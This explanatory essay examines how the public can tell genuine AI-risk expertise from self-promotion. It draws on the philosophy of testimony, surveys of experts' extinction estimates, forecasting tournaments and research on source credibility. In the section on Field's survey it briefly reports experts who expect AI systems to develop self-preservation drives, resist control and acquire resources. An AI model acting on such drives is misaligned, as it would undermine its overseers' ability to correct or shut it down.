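# How the public tells AI expertise from self-promotion in media coverage of AI risk

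## Why laypeople cannot simply check an AI expert

Most of what the public hears about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people whose claims the public cannot check, and some of the most distinguished of them contradict each other. In the autumn of 2026, American news carried opposite answers to whether advanced AI might kill everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026). Their credentials do not help a viewer much in deciding whom to believe, because the two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with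 Geoffrey Hinton (GZERO Media).

VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* covered an earlier round of this dispute in 2023, when LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and remarked that people can disagree about important things and stay friends. None of them treated the others as impostors. The dispute reached a larger audience in 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic that September, after millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or much higher.

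Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. AI sentience is the capacity of an AI system, if any has it, to feel or experience anything. Nearly everyone is a layperson on both subjects. A layperson lacks the knowledge to check a claim directly and has to rely on testimony, which means accepting the claim on another person's word.

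### Depending on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on testimony is often the rational thing to do, though it can sound like a failure to think for oneself. He believed many things without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. On his account, such beliefs rest on a layperson's good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. Those reasons support the view that the expert has done the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for the claim itself.

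Hardwig described a layperson who has not done the inquiry, may be unable to learn how to do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence, and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig still considered it rational for this person to believe the expert. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and they would become more so as the society learned more.

Experts depend on testimony too. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data took roughly 50 person-years, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Since the physicists could not check everything in their own paper, "check it yourself" is poor advice for a television viewer.

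Hardwig concluded from this that rational laypeople usually should not make up their own minds on matters where expert opinion exists. Asking good questions exposes only the more obvious quacks. But he allowed that laypeople may refuse to defer if they have grounds to think the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is bowing to pressure from colleagues. Such grounds matter more to laypeople than to other experts, because other experts can test the argument regardless of who made it.

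Hardwig also conceded that when experts are divided, a layperson has no method for deciding between them. The layperson can suspend belief or settle on a belief in a way Hardwig admitted was "nonrational". Someone watching LeCun and Bengio disagree seems to be stuck with the same choice.

### Choosing between two rival experts

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thought this was too pessimistic. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a novice who faces two putative experts with incompatible views and cannot use any opinion of his own on the subject to choose between them. Goldman argued that the novice can still learn about the speakers. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you no longer have good reason to believe him, even though you have not checked any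 of the cars. For Goldman, it is enough that the novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than the other, even if he accepts neither view outright.

He listed five kinds of evidence that might support such a choice. Each works in some fields but is harder to rely on for AI risk.

**Arguments and rebuttals.** Much of what experts say to each other is what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But a novice can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one always does and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman admitted that this evidence is unreliable, because a practised debater can seem better informed than he is. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025), the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time reports a sharper objection from the philosopher K. R. Harris, which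 is that flat-earthers also have an answer to everything. In debates about AI risk, the decisive rebuttals tend to be esoteric, such as claims about what a training method does to a model's goals, and an edited interview may leave them out.

**Agreement by other experts.** It seems natural to count heads, and Goldman showed with some probability theory why this can mislead. Evidence should move a listener according to its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is a product:

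[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

Suppose expert X is twice as likely to believe claim H if it is true as if it is false. A listener who gives H a 10% chance should raise that to about 18% on learning that X believes it. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the two factors of 2 multiply to 4, and the listener should go to about 31%. But if Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, Y's factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a thousand followers like Y.

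In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that an opinion is always worthless if it depends on another expert's, and holds that Goldman's formal argument for that claim needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion can plausibly be informative if he chose his leader with care, because his choice then gives some evidence of the leader's reliability to a listener who was unsure of it. For AI, it is hard in practice to know how independent the opinions are, since many researchers come from the same few universities and companies and have read the same arguments.

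Credentials such as degrees, posts and prizes reflect the judgement of other experts, so they can reflect those experts' mistakes too. They also do little to help a layperson choose between rivals who both have them. LeCun and Bengio, for example, won the same prize for their work on neural networks. Being good at that work does not obviously make someone good at predicting how such networks will affect humanity.

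**Interests and biases.** Goldman thought that if only one of two speakers has a reason to mislead, it is fair to trust the other more. He cited research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This test is hard to apply to the AI debate because few prominent speakers have nothing to gain or lose from being believed. LeCun has a new company, AMI Labs. People who sell AI models have an obvious stake, and people who warn about them may need donors or readers. A speaker with an interest may still be right, and it is hard to decide how much less to trust them.

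Goldman suspected that an expert's track record was the novice's best evidence. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130 was right, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Somebody who repeatedly gets such forecasts right must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. This test works badly for forecasts of human extinction, because extinction has not happened and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it did. A decade without extinction would not refute someone who had put the chance at 10%, either. Some people have forecasting records on nearer-term questions about AI, but it is uncertain how far success on those questions indicates accuracy about extinction.

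Goldman described the outcome as a cause for "neither elation nor gloom", which may be a little too optimistic for AI risk. The kind of evidence he considers best is the least available, and the more accessible kinds do not help viewers tell apart the people they most need to distinguish.

### Being an expert, seeming one and promoting oneself

Self-promoters can be real experts, and Goldman's definitions help to show why. An expert, in his strong sense, has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions about it. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not he is. Self-promotion, which is separate from both, means presenting oneself or one's work to gain attention, money, status or support.

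On Goldman's strong definition, someone who is largely wrong about the main questions of a field is not an expert in it, however much they have read. LeCun and Bengio disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so they may not both qualify as experts on that question, and no one can yet say which of them fails to. Goldman also allowed a weaker definition, under which an expert is anyone who thoroughly knows the evidence and what other researchers make of it, so experts can disagree about the main questions.

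Expertise and self-promotion can combine in four ways:

| | Promotes themselves or their work | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Has relevant expertise** | A leading researcher who discusses AI risk and a new company in the same interview | A scientist who publishes test results and turns down interviews |
| **Lacks it** | A consultant who knows little about AI and sells courses on surviving it | A professor who answers a reporter's question about a neighbouring field in good faith |

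LeCun's interview belongs in the top left cell because it also covered his plans for AMI Labs. A researcher who warned of extinction while raising money for a safety institute would belong there too. A reader can't tell from either fact who is right.

The bottom row includes both honest and dishonest people. Time summarises the philosopher Christoph Jäger's distinction between charlatans, who know they lack the competence they claim, and quacks, who believe they have it. A listener who looks for signs of lying may catch a charlatan but not a quack. Genuine experts can also become unreliable. Michel Croce, whom Time also discusses, calls them rogue experts. One example is Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2008 for discovering HIV and later supported homeopathy.

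Laypeople can easily see whether a speaker has something to sell, such as a book (the table's columns), but they have much more trouble judging whether the speaker knows the subject (the rows). They may therefore judge expertise by whether the speaker has something to sell. That inference is wrong in two of the four cells, where it leads them to dismiss an expert who has something to sell or to trust a sincere person who lacks expertise.

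### Doing the work, talking about it and judging who can

"Expert" also covers several different abilities. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans sort them into a "periodic table of expertises." They argue that much expertise depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside others and cannot fully explain.

Contributory experts can do the work of a field, such as performing surgery or building a climate model. Interactional experts cannot do that work, but they have spent enough time among those who can to discuss it fluently. Collins, a sociologist who studied gravitational-wave physics for decades, passed as one of the physicists in a test modelled on the Turing test. Interactional expertise is also common within science, according to Physics World, because managers and peer reviewers have to make decisions in areas where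 they have no training.

A formal qualification guarantees neither ability. In an example from Time, sheep farmers in Wales knew things about Chernobyl fallout on their land that credentialed scientists dismissed for a long time. In AI, some skilled engineers probably have no relevant degree, and some fluent commentators have probably never trained a model. A lay audience will find it difficult to tell the two groups apart because both speak fluently about AI.

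Laypeople can also use meta-expertise, the ability to judge who is an expert in a field without being one, as they do when they choose a plumber. Collins and Evans think its most reliable form is downward discrimination, in which someone who knows more judges someone who knows less. But people overrate their own knowledge, so it is often unclear who knows more. LeCun and Bengio, for example, each know enough to assess the other's case, and they have reached opposite conclusions about AI risk.

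Meta-expertise works better when a field has settled the question. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, cited a large scientific literature when he refused an antiviral drug to pregnant women with HIV. Collins argues that a person with no medical training could have seen the problem by searching a database, because the critical papers were old, new ones were very rare, and a leading critic had also claimed that nobody had proved HIV exists. A similar search on existential risk from AI finds eminent people on both sides of an ongoing dispute. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who is otherwise optimistic about laypeople's ability to judge scientists, advises them to suspend judgement when there is no consensus, so the viewer still faces the problem Hardwig described.

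### What is unusual about AI

Laypeople face rival experts in medicine and economics too, but AI has some features that make the choice harder.

A patient can check whether a doctor is on a medical register, and a doctor who deceives patients can lose the right to treat them. AI researchers need no licence, and there is no such register for them, let alone for people who describe themselves as experts on AI risk. Many other sciences also have no licences and rely on degrees and journals instead. In AI, a job at a well-known company often serves as the credential, which makes it hard to separate the speaker's authority from the employer's reputation.

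The most important claims concern events that have not happened. A doctor's advice about a common illness draws on evidence from thousands of earlier patients, but there is no earlier case of an AI system more capable than humanity. Experts therefore have to argue from theory, analogies and the behaviour of present systems, and they can agree about all the observations while disagreeing about what follows. With sentience, there may never even be a day when everyone can see who was right, as there is in Goldman's eclipse example, because no agreed test would show whether a system feels anything.

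Finally, companies with products to sell hold much of the evidence. They know how they trained their models, what their unreleased systems can do and what went wrong in internal tests, while outsiders mostly see what the companies publish or agree to show. This weakens the simplest rule a layperson might take from Goldman, which is to prefer the speaker with nothing to gain. An independent professor is freer to speak than an AI company's employee, who may have a large financial stake, but the employee may have seen results that the professor has not.

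## Who knows what about AI risk

"AI risk" covers several questions, and few people know enough to answer more than one or two of them. People who test present systems know most about what those systems can do, especially the few testers with access to unreleased models. How fast the systems will improve depends not only on research but also on chips, electricity and investment, which many machine-learning researchers have never studied. Whether people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves is partly a question about how training shapes a model's behaviour and partly an argument about machines nobody has built.

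Other questions depend less on computer science. A virologist knows which steps in growing a dangerous pathogen tend to fail in the laboratory, and can therefore judge how much a chatbot's instructions would help a novice. Forecasting job losses requires some knowledge of labour economics, because firms can be slow to adopt a machine that could already do the work. Choosing a policy requires knowledge of how regulators and treaties work in practice. It also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and technical experts have no special authority on that.

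Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% has taken a view, perhaps without noticing, on when very capable systems will arrive, how likely people are to lose control of them, and whether anything would stop the damage before it killed everyone. Nobody is an expert on all of these questions, so anyone who gives such an estimate is partly outside their field.

### Judging outside one's field

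Nathan Ballantyne's 2019 article "Epistemic Trespassing" describes experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Laypeople find trespassers hard to spot because the credentials are real and the audience may not know where one field ends and the next begins. Trespassers may not notice the problem either, because they are used to being right and know too little about the other subject to see what they have missed.

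Ballantyne accepted that experts sometimes need to work outside their own fields, because many questions belong to several fields at once and someone has to combine the answers. He considered three defences that an expert trespassing on another field might offer: that the other field has no evidence bearing on the question, that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles it anyway, or that the trespasser's skills carry over. Any of these can be true, but he thought trespassers should usually be much less confident than they are.

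The defence that nobody else has relevant evidence is somewhat plausible for superhuman AI, which no discipline has observed. It is much less plausible for biological weapons or unemployment, which biologists and economists have studied for decades. Occasionally, one field's evidence can settle a point. For example, if a weapon needs a material that nobody can obtain, a weapons specialist can rule out that route without knowing how a language model works. It is harder to say in the abstract whether skills carry over between fields, but researchers have partly tested this by asking computer scientists, economists and skilled forecasters the same questions about AI.

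### What surveyed experts say

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023. They contacted people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. On one question about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers, so a speaker can accurately quote either figure to make researchers sound more or less worried.

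The wording of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. One cause can't be more probable than all causes combined, which suggests that many respondents made up a number on the spot. The survey is now three years old, and even then Grace and colleagues cautioned that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it.

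*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI specialists on why people who build similar systems disagree so much about AI risk ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, two-thirds were academics. The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge.

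The clusters also differed in what they had read. Field found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence". This idea, basic to much AI safety work, is that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Field takes this to mean that the first step is to explain the concepts better.

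That may be right, but the correlation would look the same if people worried first and read about the subject afterward. People who know the vocabulary of homeopathy best are probably also the most likely to believe in it. Field's sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and they knew somewhat less about empirical machine learning than the academics did. Each side could therefore accuse the other of speaking outside its expertise. The finding is still useful to a layperson because it means a distinguished career in machine learning does not guarantee that someone has considered the arguments they are dismissing.

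Field's respondents were also less divided than talk of two camps suggests. About 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A reporter could accurately quote someone in that group as either a worrier or a sceptic.

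For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from many countries to rate 24 risks, including fraud, unemployment and environmental harm as well as dangerous AI capabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings, over three rounds in late 2025. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030.

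In this study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have had different outcomes in mind. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. People willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk may also take it more seriously than their colleagues do. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, though according to the paper the bank did not influence the results.

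A one-off survey can't show whether its respondents were right, or how their views change. Partly for those reasons, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It collects monthly forecasts, mostly on questions that events will settle. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would consult. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, provided some of the funding.

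Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions across many subjects. Most of the sixty earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast several kinds of AI disaster, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports. The answers depended heavily on which disaster the question described, as they do across the surveys:

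| Outcome | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | Published AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, by late 2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 | Mean 21.5% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event, by 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | Median 62% |
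| Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI, by 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Any row could support a headline about experts and an AI catastrophe, and the figures are hard to reconcile where they overlap. LEAP's median expert thought that if an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031. Multiplied by the 62% probability of such an event by 2050, that implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, over a slightly shorter period, for harm with a much higher death threshold. The difference may come partly from comparing a mean with a median, partly from the Delphi study's inclusion of harms to institutions and rights, and partly from which experts took part.

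The LEAP experts' forecasts differed little by field. *Introducing LEAP* compares each pair of expert groups on each relevant question about AI progress, and finds statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals disagreed a great deal, but economists as a group did not expect less progress than computer scientists, and people in industry did not expect more. A layperson therefore learns little about someone's forecast of AI progress from their job title. LEAP mostly asks about broad outcomes to which several kinds of knowledge are relevant, so job titles may still matter for narrower questions, such as whether a particular safety technique works.

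### How one LEAP question went wrong

Even careful researchers can misreport what experts believe. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The figure was attractive because it contrasted with the much bolder predictions of AI company leaders.

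But the panellists had been asked what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each of three scenarios in December 2030, not how likely rapid progress was. An expert who thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel will unanimously recognise it if it comes, could reasonably answer 20%. So could an expert who is certain that progress will not be rapid but expects a fifth of the panel to say it was. A reader commenting beneath *Introducing LEAP* compares the error to confusing a candidate's predicted share of the vote with the chance of winning the election.

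*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* also criticised the question for offering only three scenarios, which leaves no suitable answer for someone who expects something else. The Institute asked about the panel's future verdict because it wanted a result that it could score in 2030. It accepted the criticism of its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now says the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the paper with the old wording are still online. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, so the rest of the report stands, but it was the one that people arguing about the speed of AI progress were most likely to quote.

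The Institute later asked a clearer question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of whether more than half of LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This time panellists gave a probability, though still one about what the panel will say. The median expert put it at 80% and expected the agreement in 2050 if it came at all.

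### Experts and the public

The Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* is a common source for the claim that experts and the public see AI differently. Pew defined experts as people whose work or research showed expertise in AI or related fields, and found them among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States and 5,410 American adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

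The public is probably ill-informed on some technical questions, but presenting at an AI conference is not evidence of expertise on society as a whole. Pew found that 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. This is a question of labour economics, and many of those experts would be speaking outside their field if they told the public it was wrong. They also chose to work in AI, and people other than safety researchers rarely choose a field that they expect to do harm.

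LEAP shows a smaller gap. In spring 2026, 57.5% of its experts and 42.0% of its public sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The public sample is weighted to resemble the country, but it comes largely from especially engaged participants in earlier research, who may be unusually interested in technology. The public forecast slower progress than the experts on most questions, and gave a 35% chance to the AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62%. On average, the public is less hopeful about AI than the experts but also less inclined to think it will do anything dramatic, so it is too simple to call the public more frightened.

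### How accurate the forecasters have been

Opinion surveys leave out the evidence Goldman valued most, a record of being right. The best test of this so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mainly experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They answered 172 forecasting questions, exchanged arguments for four months and could win money for persuading each other.

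By 2025, events had settled 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* finds that superforecasters and experts answering within their own domains were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. For questions of this kind, forecasting skill seems to have made up for a lack of specialist knowledge, which lends some support to Ballantyne's third defence.

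The result is weaker evidence of the forecasters' skill than it first appears. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to narrowly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. For a listener, the median forecast of a well-chosen group is probably a better guide than a single brilliant forecaster.

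On AI, both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. These are the probabilities that each gave to the progress that actually occurred:

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
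| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives each result's likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The ratios run from about 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the Olympiad. The four results were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, therefore overstates the evidence. Together, the results give a listener closer to one piece of evidence than four.

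The forecasters underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. People also underestimated AI outside the tournament. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that performance on MATH and MMLU landed in the far upper tail of an earlier set of commissioned forecasts. Its author admits to underestimating progress too.

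An early result from LEAP suggests the same. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened in April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

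This complicates Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the warnings from AI company leaders. The panel may be too cautious, as the tournament's participants were about AI, so the gap is weaker evidence than it could have seemed in November 2025, when they published it, that the leaders were exaggerating to promote their products. Company leaders have also overestimated AI's progress. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and it did not. The panellists have raised their forecasts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50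 to 7.89.

### Why a good record says little about extinction

The better forecasters do not agree about extinction, so laypeople cannot simply adopt their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view.

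The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was about 3%. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of their views on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

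Short-run questions mostly measure how fast AI is improving, but an extinction forecast depends on much else. Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2050, but one thinks this would lead to catastrophe 20% of the time and the other 0.2%. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 10% and 0.1%, and no benchmark result will show which is right. Something like this happened in the tournament, where the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. In a later exercise with 22 participants, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues paired people from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

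Waiting would not do much to show which group is right either. The AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so the chance of avoiding it is 97% by one estimate and 99.62% by the other. Survival to 2100 would therefore be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.03.

The makeup of the groups and the reliability of their estimates are also in doubt. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the full report quoted in comments on the tournament's announcement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and those who stayed may not have been typical. In a separate survey of the public, the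 median estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Experts are probably less sensitive to this than laypeople, but nobody has shown by how much. Even a small fraction of that effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

The benchmark results bear indirectly on extinction. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, because they expect rapid progress to leave society less time to adapt. Someone who trusts those judgements and has seen AI improve faster than forecast has a reason to move towards the higher figure. That reason rests on the speed of progress, so it applies whether or not the speaker on television predicted it.

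## The cues listeners use to judge a speaker

Most people who watch an interview about AI haven't seen the speaker's forecasting record, so they judge the speaker by cues in the interview, such as how sure the speaker sounds, how technical the language is, and whether the conclusion fits what they already think. Psychologists have studied these cues since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly using advice on topics like stocks, sport and health. The main experiments did not use people speaking about AI, so applying their findings to the AI debate is an inference, and it is safer for some cues than for others.

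### Competence, integrity and goodwill

On the standard account, people judge whether a speaker knows the subject, is honest about it and means well. Aristotle had a similar list. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the best-known early experiment, which took place at Yale University. Students read articles on four current controversies, and the source named at the end of each article varied. One article discussed whether anyone could build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

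The source's name made a large difference to students' opinions. Trusted sources had a net effect in 23.0% of cases and distrusted ones in 6.6%, counting the cases in which students moved towards an article's position minus those in which they moved away. For the submarine article, the figures were 36% and zero. But students learned about as many facts from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted.

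The main analysis covered only 61 students, and the effect varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions than Fortune magazine did. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeming honest from that of seeming knowledgeable, because Yale students presumably thought Pravda both less honest than Oppenheimer and less well informed about American submarines.

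Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their net effect had fallen to about 12%, while the distrusted sources' had risen to 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. Later researchers found this "sleeper effect" less reliable than once thought, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, though a 2004 synthesis found it does occur under some conditions, such as when people think hard about the message when they receive it. A viewer who dismisses a salesman's claim about AI may therefore partly believe it a month later.

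More recent work measures the three qualities separately. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, developed the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, on which people rate an expert on 14 pairs of opposites, such as competent–incompetent and honest–dishonest. The pairs form scales for expertise, integrity and benevolence (goodwill). In one experiment, 137 people read a short blog post about neurology and rated six people who might have written it. These are the average ratings out of 7:

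| Possible author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student in his third semester | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Internationally recognised professor | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Researcher whose colleagues say he withheld contrary findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Researcher who campaigns for open data | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Researcher accused of rushing out a drug for profit | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
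| Researcher who wants his work to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

The professor's knowledge barely raised his ratings for honesty, but misconduct lowered a researcher's expertise rating by more than a point. That drop is partly sensible, since a scientist who hides results or skips safety tests is doing bad science. But participants may also have let a general dislike affect every rating. They hardly separated honesty from good intentions, and those two scales correlated at 0.71 in an earlier sample of 345 students. The participants were mostly young, educated German women, so the exact numbers may not apply to a television audience.

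If audiences for AI coverage react the same way, someone who decides that LeCun or Bengio has bad motives may also conclude that he knows less about neural networks, even though bad motives don't imply less knowledge.

### Confidence

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers. The advisers estimated the chances that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise, according to Wake Forest, Stone's university. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks given a 70% chance of rising would rise. The other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the third,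 that adviser's confidence affected how often they thought he or she had been right.

Trusting a confident speaker can be reasonable. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) notes that confidence and accuracy often go together, although the link can be weak and some studies find none. But anyone can sound confident, and a self-promoter risks nothing by doing so unless somebody checks their claims.

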